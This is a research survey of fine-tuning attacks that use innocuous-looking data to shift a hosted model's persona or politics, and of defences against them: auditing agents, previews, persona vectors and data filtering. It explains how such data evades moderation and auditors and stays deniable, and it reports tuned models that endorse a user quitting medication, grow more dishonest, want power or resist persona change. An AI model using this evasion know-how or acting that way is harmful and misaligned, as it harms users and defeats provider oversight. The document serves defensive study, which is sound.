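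A persona shift changes how the model responds to everyone who uses it. Graham and colleagues warn that someone could use their work to steer a model with data that passes moderation and harm the people who later use it. When a user told their supplement-sales model about grandiose delusions and said they had stopped taking antipsychotic medication, the model supported the decision. The user wasn't seeking anything forbidden, so a test that counts answers to forbidden requests would not include such a conversation. A tuned model could refuse all 330 of Egler and colleagues' requests and still support this user's decision to stop taking medication.

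Two of the other attacks, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, also affect ordinary users. I doubt many attackers would choose emergent misalignment for a product, because users would soon complain about an openly malicious model. Subliminal learning is the closer alternative. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes using it to give models specific social biases, such as racism or sexism, through creative writing and code. Draganov and colleagues were concerned with a political danger they call "secret loyalties", in which models covertly advance somebody's interests. Their tuned models came to favour Ronald Reagan, Stalin, Catholicism or the United Kingdom.

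Ye and colleagues used both approaches in the same project. Methods taken from subliminal learning did best when the aim was a preference, such as favouring academia. Searching directly for ordinary-looking data worked more consistently across all eight behaviours, including the nineteenth-century persona. They warn that the comparison isn't fair because the methods had different computing budgets and amounts of tuning. The results still suggest that the two attacks suit somewhat different aims, as an attacker who only wants a model to speak well of a company doesn't need to change its whole character.

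### How well the attacker can steer

Attacks that encode or plant harmful examples show the model the behavior the attacker wants. Persona-pattern data only implies that behavior, so the model may learn something else. The classical-music data moved GPT-4.1 to the political left on some subjects and to the right on others, and the data about Terry's sports teams produced no clear partisan lean.

Even data that moved the model in the intended political direction had side effects that an attacker would have no reason to want. Graham and colleagues gave their models 160 choices about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or which way to stir. The models trained on right-leaning data preferred right, clockwise and starboard, while those trained on left-leaning data preferred left and counterclockwise. Choices between east and west did not change, and the researchers suspect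 that the effect on directions is shallow. It is harmless in a chatbot, but it shows that the attacker has only loose control over what a model learns from the data. It could also reveal the attack, since a tester would have no political reason to expect a preference for stirring clockwise.

The best evidence that someone can choose which behaviour the fine-tuning produces comes from Ye and colleagues. Their automated search produced at least 517 datasets for each of the eight behaviours they targeted, though this took a lot of searching. When a stricter judge rechecked 9,119 candidates, 28% did not raise the intended behaviour above its normal rate. Most of the datasets also caused behaviours that the search wasn't targeting.

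Some personas transfer between models better than others. Of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found for the nineteenth-century persona, 85% also affected all five of the other models they tried. For a behaviour involving drunk driving, the figure was 55%. An attacker who develops data on one model therefore can't be sure of the same result after uploading it to a host that offers a different model. Graham and colleagues' weaker results on Gemma-3 also suggest that the effect depends on the model.

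Other attacks also have problems with control. Draganov and colleagues' data about Reagan had a success rate of 96% on Qwen3-14B but 6% on Gemma-4-12B. Mukherjee and colleagues could partly predict how far a behaviour would spread to other subjects when the data was openly unsafe or sycophantic, but that helps only an attacker willing to upload data that a reader can recognise as bad. The effects of persona-pattern data seem to me harder to control than those of encoded or planted examples. I am much less sure how it compares with subliminal data, because nobody has tested the two on equal terms.

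Persona-pattern data also depends on what the model already knows. A forum post, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, reports that examples in the prompt were enough to give three large open-weight models new personas, without any training. Since the weights hadn't changed, the models must already have been able to represent those characters. The effect did not occur with every dataset. If training works in the same way, an attacker should find it easy to hint at a famous dictator and very hard to hint at an obscure local politician. To teach the model a character it has never met, the attacker would have to spell out the character's views in the examples, and the file would no longer look innocuous. (I infer this from the persona explanation. The post does not test it.)

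Other attacks have different requirements. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* notes that encoded attacks need a fairly capable model, presumably because it has to learn the code from scratch. Egler and colleagues considered subliminal learning an unlikely attack on hosted services, since the attacker may need a misaligned model of the same architecture to write the data. Draganov and colleagues have since weakened that argument by showing that training on data written by Gemma-3 changed GPT-4.1.

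### How easily the attacker can deny it

If a customer uploads encoded instructions for a crime, anyone who decodes them has evidence of bad intent. A file of right-leaning answers about business finance contains no hidden message that could prove intent, and a company might upload it simply because it wants an assistant that talks that way.

Ye and colleagues' naturalness scores support this point. They had a language model compare datasets in pairs and judge which looked more like real data for training an assistant. Many of their datasets scored as high as a sample of genuine training data, while the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment often scored too low to fit on their chart. Machine-learning researchers repeated some of the comparisons. They agreed with the model in 54% of cases, disagreed in 23%, and saw no difference in the rest.

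The same researchers also struggled to identify what a dataset was for. Their success rate falls from 63% to 21% if only the behaviour the search had targeted counts as correct, and guessing would score 12.5% by that measure. A provider's reviewer would have a harder task, because they would have no list of behaviours to choose from and wouldn't know whether the file had a side effect at all. A provider that accuses a customer may be unable to show that the customer expected the side effect, especially since ordinary fine-tuning has unwanted side effects too.

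Some persona-pattern files are harder to defend than the business files. Few businesses could explain why they needed 90 answers that all fit Hitler's biography and carry the same odd formatting instruction. Subliminal data may be at least as deniable as the business files, since Draganov and colleagues' examples simply look like an attempt to make a model concise. But the business files are clearly easier to defend than encoded or visibly flawed data, which probably matters most to an attacker who sells or donates datasets and wants to keep doing so.

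### Use outside research

Researchers have run persona-pattern attacks on OpenAI's service, but there is no publicly documented case of a customer, data supplier or anyone else trying one on real users.

The closest documented event was an accident. Ye and colleagues, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, report that a dataset about business skills made the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, more dishonest. The data looked like ordinary training material unrelated to honesty, and the problem was discovered only after Anthropic had released the model. Anthropic then used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

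Anthropic's accident shows that innocuous-looking training data can have harmful side effects outside the laboratory. It was not an attack and did not involve hosted fine-tuning, and increased dishonesty is a narrower change than a new persona. But a leading developer missed the problem while training its own model on data it had chosen, and a small company that tunes a model on a purchased dataset would probably do no better. The accident also makes denial more plausible, because a supplier whose data had corrupted a customer's model could truthfully say that the same thing had happened to Anthropic.

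The lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence that none have occurred. Users may assume a strange answer is just a chatbot error. The company that deployed the model might find the cause only if it compared the model with the original. Providers are in the best position to know because they hold the training files and the models. But Microsoft and OpenAI don't say in their descriptions of the checks whether they have ever caught such a fine-tuning job.

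I also find a more mundane explanation fairly persuasive. The attack mainly suits people who supply training data for somebody else's product, because anyone who runs a chatbot can write a persona into the system message. These suppliers are a smaller group, and they couldn't easily test or correct the result after handing over the data.

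## What auditing the dataset and the tuned model together can catch

A provider of hosted fine-tuning has the training file and the model from before and after training, so it can compare them before anyone uses the tuned model. Egler and colleagues built an auditor to do this, a language model with tools that investigates one fine-tuning job at a time and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10.

### How the auditor works

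The auditor is Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model given written instructions but no extra training. It can read the training file one example at a time, or have a smaller model work through the whole file in blocks of 100 examples. It can also put the same question to the original and tuned models and compare their answers, or run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, unchanged or adapted to resemble the training file. For tasks such as handling coded text, it can write short programs. The auditor chooses its own steps and decides when it has enough evidence to give a score. Fine-tuning jobs that score at or above a threshold count as adversarial.

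The researchers kept the instructions general so the auditor would not look only for known attacks. They chose Sonnet over the larger Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material.

The auditor was tested on 13 tuned OpenAI models. Eight reproduced published attacks. Two of these used harmless examples that weaken refusals, two used secret codes, and one hid ten adversarial examples among 990 ordinary ones. The other three used insecure code, insecure code tied to a trigger, and number lists written by a misaligned model. The five harmless jobs used general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, the HelpSteer dataset, data linking proteins to diseases, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code requested for teaching. With each combination of tools, the auditor examined every model 20 times, starting afresh each time, for a total of 160 audits of attacks and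 100 of harmless jobs.

A detector that flags every job catches every attack, so the detection rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of harmless jobs flagged as adversarial. The table shows how many of the attack audits resulted in a flag at three false positive rates.

| What the auditor could use | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
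| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus block-by-block reading | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools, including programming | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the auditor caught almost nothing by questioning the models, 23.1% by reading the data, and 56.2% by using all its tools.

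### Why the auditor needs the data to choose its tests

Without the training file, an auditor has to guess what to ask the model. Egler and colleagues print an excerpt from one audit report for each job, and most of the excerpts include results from the 330 harmful requests. The third column of the next table gives the results after the auditor adapted the prompts to the file, for example by adding a system message it found there.

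| Fine-tuning job | Harmful answers, ordinary prompts | Harmful answers, adapted prompts | Risk score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New identity that obeys the user | 10% | 84% | 9 |
| Harmless answers that weaken refusals | 0.7% | 31.3% | 9 |
| Ten planted examples in 1,000 | 2.3% | 51.0% | 9 |
| Code based on letter substitution | – | 48.7% | 9 |
| Code that reads like poetry | 14.3% | 34.7% | 9 |
| Insecure code with a trigger | 6.3% | 40.3% | 9 |
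| Insecure code | 11% | – | 8 |
| Number lists from a misaligned model | 4.3% | – | 6 |
| *Harmless:* insecure code for teaching | 1.7% | – | 6 |
| *Harmless:* proteins and diseases | 7.3% | – | 6 |
| *Harmless:* Kashmiri texts | 7% | – | 4 |
| *Harmless:* HelpSteer | 2.3% | – | 3 |
| *Harmless:* Alpaca | 7.3% | – | 2 |

With ordinary prompts, the scores of the harmless jobs and the attacks overlap, and four of the attacks did better than the Alpaca model. The adapted prompts separate the two groups, but the auditor could write them only because it had read the training file. In the file with the trigger, it noticed that about half the examples contained the same string, then ran the test with and without that string.

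The original model serves as a control. Given the system message from the ten planted examples, it gave harmful answers 5.3% of the time, while the tuned model gave them 51.0% of the time. The message alone had little effect, so the difference must come from the training.

Reading the data helps much less when it shows few signs of an attack. With all tools and the threshold at 9, the auditor caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, but it caught the number lists least often. When it did catch them, it often did so because it mistook the wording of the prompts for an attempt to weaken refusals. In the sample report, the tuned model gave slightly fewer harmful answers than the original (4.3% against 5.3%), and the auditor described a weakness it had also found in the original, so its score of 6 was partly luck.

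The poetic code was harder to detect than letter substitution because the auditor had to keep track of more text. An auditor that looked at a few rows usually missed the planted examples, but reading the dataset block by block found them. The insecure code with a trigger received some of the highest average scores. The researchers suspect that Sonnet was helped by material in its training data about "sleeper agents", models with hidden triggers. Its training data can't have helped in the same way with persona-pattern attacks, because the work on bird names and dictators came out after these audits.

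The insecure code in the sample report just missed the threshold. The auditor found serious flaws in the code and harmful answers on other subjects, but still judged the problem to be mainly one of programming.

### How much weight the 56% can bear

The 1% false positive rate comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs. If the audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%. They were not independent, because the auditor examined the same five models 20 times each. If one legitimate job in ten were of a kind that the auditor always flags, the true false positive rate would be at least 10%, but a random sample of five jobs would still have about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including none of that kind.

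The detection rate is also sensitive to that one false alarm. The 56.2% is 90 of the 160 attack audits, of which ten scored 10 and 80 scored 9. If a second harmless audit had scored 9, a provider would have had to raise the threshold to 10 to keep the false positive rate at 1%, and the auditor caught only 6.2% of attacks at that threshold. This sensitivity probably explains why detection at 1% was only 4.2% without the programming tool. At a 5% false positive rate, the two sets of tools did almost equally well.

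The 56.2% is also the best result from nine combinations of tools tested on the same 13 jobs, and picking the best result afterward tends to overstate performance. The auditor with the training data, questions and the adapted test may be a safer choice because it caught 45.3% of the attacks with no false alarms.

Some of the false alarms seem to come from chance, and repeating the audit can reduce those. Egler and colleagues had one auditor review the transcripts of ten others before doing its own investigation. When the auditors could only read the training data and question the models, this raised the detection rate without false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. A single audit with those tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten audits and a review would cost around a tenth as much as the average job.

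### What a flag would mean to a provider

The value of a flag depends on how many of the jobs are attacks. If $a$ is the share of jobs that are adversarial, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{d\,a}{d\,a + f\,(1-a)}$$

Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs and 100 are adversarial. With a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, the auditor catches 56 attacks and flags 999 harmless jobs, so about 5% of the jobs it flags are adversarial. With 1,000 adversarial jobs, it catches 562 and flags 990 harmless ones, and that share rises to about 36%. Nobody outside the providers knows which case is closer to reality, and attacks may well be rarer than in either.

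If the true false positive rate were 5.4%, the upper end of the interval above, only 1% of the flags in the first case would be correct. Half of them would be correct if the rate were about one in 1,800. A provider would need to audit about 5,300 separate harmless jobs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low.

A provider could hardly reject a customer's job because of a flag that is wrong 19 times out of 20. It could use the flag to choose which jobs get a longer audit or a human reviewer, since 1,055 cases are far easier to review than 100,000. That works only if the longer audit makes different mistakes, and an auditor that misinterprets protein data once will probably do so again.

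### What the auditor would make of a persona

None of the 13 jobs used persona-pattern data. The file that gave the model a new, obedient identity came closest, but its examples describe that identity openly, so a reader can find it in a single row.

The same auditor would probably do worse on a file of right-leaning economics answers. The smaller model that reads the file in blocks has instructions to copy out any lines that point to an attack, and a persona-pattern file has none. This model sees 100 examples together but reports on them one by one. A provider could easily change that by asking it what kind of person would have written all 100 answers. The earlier calculation with candidate personas showed that a file can contain ample evidence of a character even when no single example reveals it.

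The scoring instructions are a bigger obstacle. Under them, the auditor mainly judges whether the tuned model refuses harmful requests and how useful its harmful answers would be. One instruction, to check whether the model responds harmfully to harmless requests, does fit a persona shift. But the auditor would first have to think of a harmless request that brings out the persona, such as a plain question about immigrants. In the sample reports on Alpaca and HelpSteer, the auditor noticed some questionable political content and still gave scores of 2 and 3. That content had been requested, so the reports are only weak evidence of how the auditor would treat unprompted extremism.

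The auditor has the advantage of being able to question both models on any topic. If it noticed the slant in the economics answers, it might well ask about crime or religion next. Testing this would take few resources, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

### Whether stronger auditors do better

Egler and colleagues also tried two models besides Claude Sonnet 4 with access to the training data and questions. OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, raised fewer false alarms but mostly failed to get harmful answers from the tuned models. Sonnet 4 is now an old model, but no one appears to have repeated the full test, including the harmless fine-tuning jobs, with a 2026 model. Several newer studies test parts of the task.

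According to *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), when GPT-5.5 and two other recent models saw only the data, they almost always flagged two of the older attack types but never flagged two other harmless-looking datasets.

The datasets that Ye and colleagues collected are closer to persona-pattern data. Three versions of GPT-5.6 read each dataset and picked its intended side effect from a list of eight. All three picked wrongly for 20% of the 6,575 datasets. Claude Opus 4.8 had four guesses and no list, and none of its guesses was close for 19% of the datasets. Some of these misses may not be real errors, because the auditor may have named another side effect that the dataset does have. The datasets also came from a search for data that deceives language models, so ordinary datasets should be easier to audit. Larger models were not reliably better at the task,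 so the next release may not fix the problem.

A provider's question is harder than picking from a list, because most files have no serious side effect. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked several models a similar question, whether training a given model on a given dataset would make a type of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy, clearly more common. On a test set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 51.0%, no better than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 86% in Ye and colleagues' experiment, but every dataset there had an effect.

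Chen and colleagues made better predictions by splitting the question into steps. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 searches the dataset for corrupting patterns and writes a report. A language model then scores how strongly those patterns point towards each type of misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how common the misbehaviour was after other training runs and how often the original model already shows it. Given one case in which the misbehaviour emerged and one in which it didn't, this system ranks them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with at most 65% for models asked directly. However, the datasets that caused misbehaviour mostly contained flawed answers, so the result may not hold for datasets of accurate answers.

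*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models tuned to have hidden behaviours, among them secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. Such loyalties and biases are closer to a persona than forbidden answers are. The investigating agent had more success with models that had learned the behaviour from documents than with those that had learned it from example conversations. Persona-pattern data consists of example conversations, so models tuned on it may be among the harder ones to audit. Since all 56 models have a hidden behaviour, the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that has none.

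*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) has much better evidence on false alarms. Its audit looks for biased content in a tuned model's answers on a particular task. The audit caught 64 of 108 poisoned models and raised no false alarms in 430 evaluations of clean tasks. If those evaluations were independent, the actual false positive rate is probably below 0.7%. The audit caught 49 of the 53 models in which the attack worked at least 60% of the time, but only 15 of the 55 in which it worked less often. Because the audit relies on words and content that recur in the answers, it may miss a persona that shows up as a different opinion on each subject.

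### What a few-shot preview adds

A provider can also run a few-shot preview before training. Graham and colleagues drew five random sets of five examples from each training file and put each set in the untuned model's prompt. They told the model to continue in the same style, perspective and values on all topics, then asked it the same questions they asked the tuned models.

On economics itself, the preview came close to the effect of fine-tuning. The right-leaning examples moved the answers by −0.21 in the preview and by −0.26 after fine-tuning, where negative numbers again mean a move to the right. The preview did not come as close on other subjects. The figures below are averages over ten categories, from the appendix table that compares the two methods.

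| Training file | Preview | Fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left-leaning economics | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Right-leaning economics | −0.01 | −0.21 |

For the left-leaning file, the preview showed the right direction on every topic and nearly three quarters of the shift. For the right-leaning file, it showed almost no shift on average and was sometimes in the wrong direction. On criminal justice, for example, the preview moved left by 0.07, while the tuned model moved right by 0.28. Graham and colleagues conclude that a preview indicates the direction of the shift with little effort, but that seems too strong for the right-leaning file.

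The preview may be biased to the left, because an instruction to answer with a perspective and values could make GPT-4.1 more willing to voice the mildly left-leaning opinions it already has. The classical-music file fits this explanation, since its preview moved left by 0.19 on criminal justice, although fine-tuning on the file moved the model slightly right. If the preview is biased, a provider should compare it with one made from a neutral file. The left- and right-leaning economics previews differ by 0.16 and the tuned models by 0.42, so the difference between the previews has the correct direction and about two fifths of the size.

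Previews can also overstate a change. For the dataset in which the assistant claims to be conscious, the preview showed the 20 related attitudes in 27.4% of answers on average, close to the 31.5% after fine-tuning. The individual attitudes matched much less closely. The preview showed a wish for more power in 87% of answers, against 51% after fine-tuning, and objections to a change of persona in 28%, against 54%.

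Previewing a dataset's effect by putting examples in the model's prompt failed most clearly for insecure code. On eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, where higher scores mean better-aligned answers, the model scored 94.2 with the insecure code in its prompt and 87.8 after fine-tuning on it. When asked for its wish, it scored 98 in the preview and 66 after fine-tuning. The researchers think that prompting can't override safety training the way fine-tuning can. This is a serious limitation, because providers most need advance warning of the answers that safety training suppresses.

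Random selection can also miss the persona when only a few examples carry it. The file with 90 answers based on Hitler's biography also contained 3,000 ordinary examples. A random sample of five would miss all 90 about 86% of the time, and a sample of 25 would miss them all about 48% of the time. A provider would do better to group similar examples and preview each group.

An auditing agent could run previews itself, because the tool that Egler and colleagues gave their agent for questioning the original model also lets the agent write the system message.

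### Telling an attack from a brand voice

Even if an auditor reliably detects that a fine-tuning job has changed a model's persona, the provider still doesn't know whether anyone meant harm, because many legitimate customers want a persona. A bank may want its assistant to sound cautious and formal, and a games company may want a sarcastic one. Either choice could also change the model's opinions on subjects the customer never considered.

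An innocent company and an attacker could upload the same 50 workplace-policy answers, and an auditor with access only to the data and the models would have no basis for scoring the two jobs differently. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the customer's description of the product, the source of the data, or other jobs from the same account.

Egler and colleagues classified their 13 jobs by origin, so attacks from the literature counted as adversarial and ordinary datasets as benign. But some benign jobs scored high for good reason. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests in that language, and the protein model answered questions about weapons that the original model had refused. A high enough score for either would count as a false alarm in the study, although a provider would surely want to know about both problems. The researchers acknowledge that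 a provider may block fine-tuning that does harm by accident.

Judging what the training did to the model seems more workable than judging what the customer intended. That standard needs a baseline, since almost any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat. Chen and colleagues count an increase in misbehaviour only if it is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless training causes in the same model. A provider could apply the same rule to changes in outlook.

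The size of a shift would still be a poor test of harm. Graham and colleagues' balanced economics file moved GPT-4.1 by about −0.05, which could serve as a rough measure of ordinary drift. The HR file (+0.15) and the right-leaning business file (−0.14) both moved it much further. A provider that blocked all shifts this large would turn away customers who only wanted a consistent tone, and would be deciding which political leanings a company's chatbot may have.

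Harmful answers give better grounds for blocking a job. The model tuned on the business file gave extreme answers to some plain questions and pushed back less against dangerous delusions than the original model did. Asked about the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, it said the text "hit a nerve". No honest customer would want that from a financial assistant. The HR model gave no extreme answers to the plain questions and pushed back about as firmly as the original. Based on these tests, the provider would block the business job and allow the HR job, even if an innocent company had sent the business file and an attacker had sent the HR file.

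The choice of questions can make this standard unfair. On prompts that probe far-left views, the HR model scored 0.33 for extremity, against 0.11 for the original model. A provider that relied on the plain questions alone would miss this increase, and might block conservative voices more often than progressive ones. It would need questions that could expose several kinds of extremism, asked in contexts that resemble the training file in case the behaviour depends on a trigger.

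When the model has changed a lot but not in a clearly harmful way, the provider could tell the customer how it now leans on subjects outside the training data and let them decide what to do. This would help most when the customer bought the training data in good faith. If the provider keeps its test questions private, an attacker would learn little from the notice, since they can already query both the original and tuned models.

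## What internal measurements and changes to training add

An auditor that can only question a model has to think of the right question. A provider that holds the weights can also change how the training runs and measure the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token (a word or part of a word). A company that licenses only the finished model can't change the training or measure activations.

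### Scoring a training file with persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed using persona vectors to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as dishonesty. A provider can compute one from the untuned model.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, describe the calculation step by step. They write five system messages that ask for a trait and five that ask for its opposite, then combine each message with the same 30 questions. This gives 150 prompts per side. At one layer, they record the activations just before the model would begin its answer. They average each side, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1:

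$$d = \frac{\bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-} \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{h}^{+}$ and $\bar{h}^{-}$ are the average activations with the trait and with its opposite. Both averages use the same questions, so the subject matter cancels out and the difference mainly reflects the character. To choose the layer, the researchers add candidate vectors to the model's activations and look for a layer where this strongly changes the answers without making them incoherent. Runjin Chen's version takes the activations from the model's answers instead of from the end of the prompt.

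To score a training example, the provider runs the prompt and the desired answer through the untuned model, averages the activations over the answer's tokens, and projects this average onto the vector:

$$s = \bar{h}_{\text{answer}} \cdot d$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses the same formula to measure how strongly a model's answers in economic games express a trait. Topic and format also affect the score, so the provider needs scores from comparable ordinary answers as a baseline.

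This method is more promising against persona-pattern data than judging rows one at a time, because the provider can average the scores over a whole file. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each answer in a file scores 0.3 standard deviations above ordinary answers on a vector for snobbery. No single answer would look unusual. But the average of 200 independent answers has a standard error of only about 0.07 standard deviations, so the difference would stand out clearly if the provider had thought to check for snobbery.

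The closest test, *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless-looking wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Files with more blatant errors scored higher for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism before training, and made the model more misaligned. Within each subject, a provider could have used these scores to rank the files by risk.

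The scores were less useful in a second experiment, which covered 12 false claims about current events. The researchers had a model write two files of answers for each claim. For the first file, they told it just to assert the falsehood, and for the second, they gave it a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. The first kind of file caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims, but both kinds scored about the same on all eight persona vectors. The scores reflected the falsehood but not how much misalignment training on it would cause.

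Content filters detected even less. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these files, although it flagged most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice used for comparison.

Data made up of false claims differs from persona-pattern data. Graham and colleagues mention persona vectors only as future work, and nobody seems to have used them to score the economics or music files. Some traits are also hard to measure. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard way of calculating a vector fails for certain traits, though a vector from a related fine-tuned model can sometimes be used instead.

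### Following the vectors during training

Nghiem and colleagues use their vectors to monitor seven traits while a model trains: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and measure how far its average activations have moved along each vector. A statistical model fitted to earlier training runs then predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven measurements.

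The researchers tested this on 468 checkpoints of four open-weight models, with three datasets they had not used in the fitting. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 met that criterion.

| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Movement along seven trait vectors | 1.8% | 2.0% |
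| Movement along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the internal shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

These are very good results for the seven traits, but they depend on the statistical model. A simple linear model using the same measurements missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of the safe ones. Fitting the monitor also requires examples of training that went wrong. In one test, removing a dataset of dangerous sports advice from the fitting data raised the share of dangerous checkpoints missed to 68.0%. Applied to a larger Qwen model, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on that model's own training runs reduced the misses to 16.4%.

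None of the datasets contained innocuous persona data, and none of the seven traits concerns political outlook. A provider would have to add suitable traits and collect examples of persona shifts for the fitting. It couldn't rely on the size of an internal shift alone, because harmless training also causes large shifts. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the dangerous sports advice with safe answers to the same questions, the Llama model's activations still moved 72% as far, but fewer than 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

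It is also unclear how widely such signals generalize. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor worked on several datasets, but these came from the same small body of research on emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* raised doubts about stable internal signatures that apply here too.

### Reading the difference between two models

The original and tuned models differ internally even on text that has nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this to look for changes without naming a trait in advance. They run 10,000 random web texts through both models and record the activations of the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. They then average the differences at each position $j$:

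$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right)$$

$N$ is the number of texts and $x_i$ is the $i$-th text. Differences that vary from text to text largely cancel out, leaving what fine-tuning added regardless of the text.

The researchers turn this average into words in two main ways. They insert it into the model's processing of a short prompt and record which words the model then predicts. They also add a magnified version to the tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. With the first method, the predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the second, the model was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist and wrote about a cat coffee.

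Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 tuned models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no internal measurements did so for only 39%. Neither agent saw the training data.

However, "broad purpose" was a fairly low bar. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the agent could pass by identifying the subject as medicine. Identifying only the subject would not help a provider who has the file and already knows it is about economics. The provider needs to know whether the trace shows only an interest in free markets or also the character who holds those views. The agent reached the more detailed grades for 30% of the models.

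The 33 models had learned false facts, harmful advice, a guessing game or a love of cats, so none of them was trained on innocuous-looking data crafted to shift a persona. The cat model comes closest, but it acquired its preference through subliminal learning.

Persona-pattern data might still leave a trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting to something all the training examples share, which could include a persona. When they cancelled the shift, the tuned models became worse at predicting their training data. But using fewer examples weakened the trace in their experiments, and Graham and colleagues' files contain at most 200 examples.

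Internal measurements can also help a provider choose test questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures the distance between a question and the average training example in the untuned model's activations. This distance strongly predicts how misaligned the tuned model's answer will be. A provider could test the questions closest to the fine-tuning data first. This should help when a behaviour depends on prompts that resemble the training context, but it could work poorly for a persona shift, where training on economics data may lead to misaligned answers about ethnic groups.

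### Filtering rows that weaken safety

*DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) scores training examples by how likely they are to weaken a model's refusals. It combines measurements from three open-weight models so that a provider can reuse the scores when tuning a different model.

Wu and colleagues first slightly change each layer's weights in each of the three models to find which layers most influence refusals. They then run harmful requests through the model, paired with either a safe or an unsafe answer. They extract several main directions from the activations for the unsafe answers, which together form an "unsafe subspace". They build a "safe subspace" from the safe answers in the same way. Several directions can capture more of the variation among unsafe answers than a single vector would.

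For a training example with activations $h$, the alignment with a subspace is

$$\phi(h, U) = \frac{\lVert UU^{\top}h \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

where the columns of $U$ are the directions that span the subspace. The result is the share of the squared length of $h$ that lies within the subspace, from 0 to 1. The risk score is the alignment with the unsafe subspace minus the alignment with the safe one, averaged over the three models. If an example had unsafe alignments of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 and safe alignments of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, for instance, its score would be 0.2.

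The provider can remove the examples with the highest scores, or keep them and exclude only their riskiest passages from the training loss. After ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, Phi-3-medium complied with 62.0% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. The rate was 17.2% after removing risky examples and 11.2% after excluding risky passages, compared with 59.1% after removing examples at random. Both targeted methods lowered the model's score on a test of general usefulness by less than one percentage point.

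*DataShield* (2026), a separate paper with the same name, uses a single direction for compliance. It estimates each example's effect with little compute by projecting the answer and the prompt's last token onto this direction, then subtracting the prompt's value from the answer's. Removing the riskiest examples also preserved safety in its experiments with a Qwen model.

Both methods define the unwanted trait in advance as compliance with harmful requests, and neither paper describes a test on innocuous persona data. To target a different trait, a provider could replace the safe and unsafe answers with, say, moderate and extremist ones. But removing the worst rows would still work poorly on a file in which nearly every row carries the persona, because the remaining rows would push the model toward the same persona, perhaps a little less strongly.

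### Mixing in generic data

If the pattern is spread across the whole file, the provider can try to dilute it. The only remedy Graham and colleagues tested was retraining their two economics models with an equal number of ordinary helpful-assistant examples. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, which remained statistically significant in all ten ideological categories, while the right-leaning model's shift remained significant in only two.

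The difference between the two models may be related to tone. Rewriting the economics answers in an ordinary assistant's style had also weakened the right-leaning shift more than the left-leaning one. Generic data has the same style, so it may work partly by moving the model back towards its usual style.

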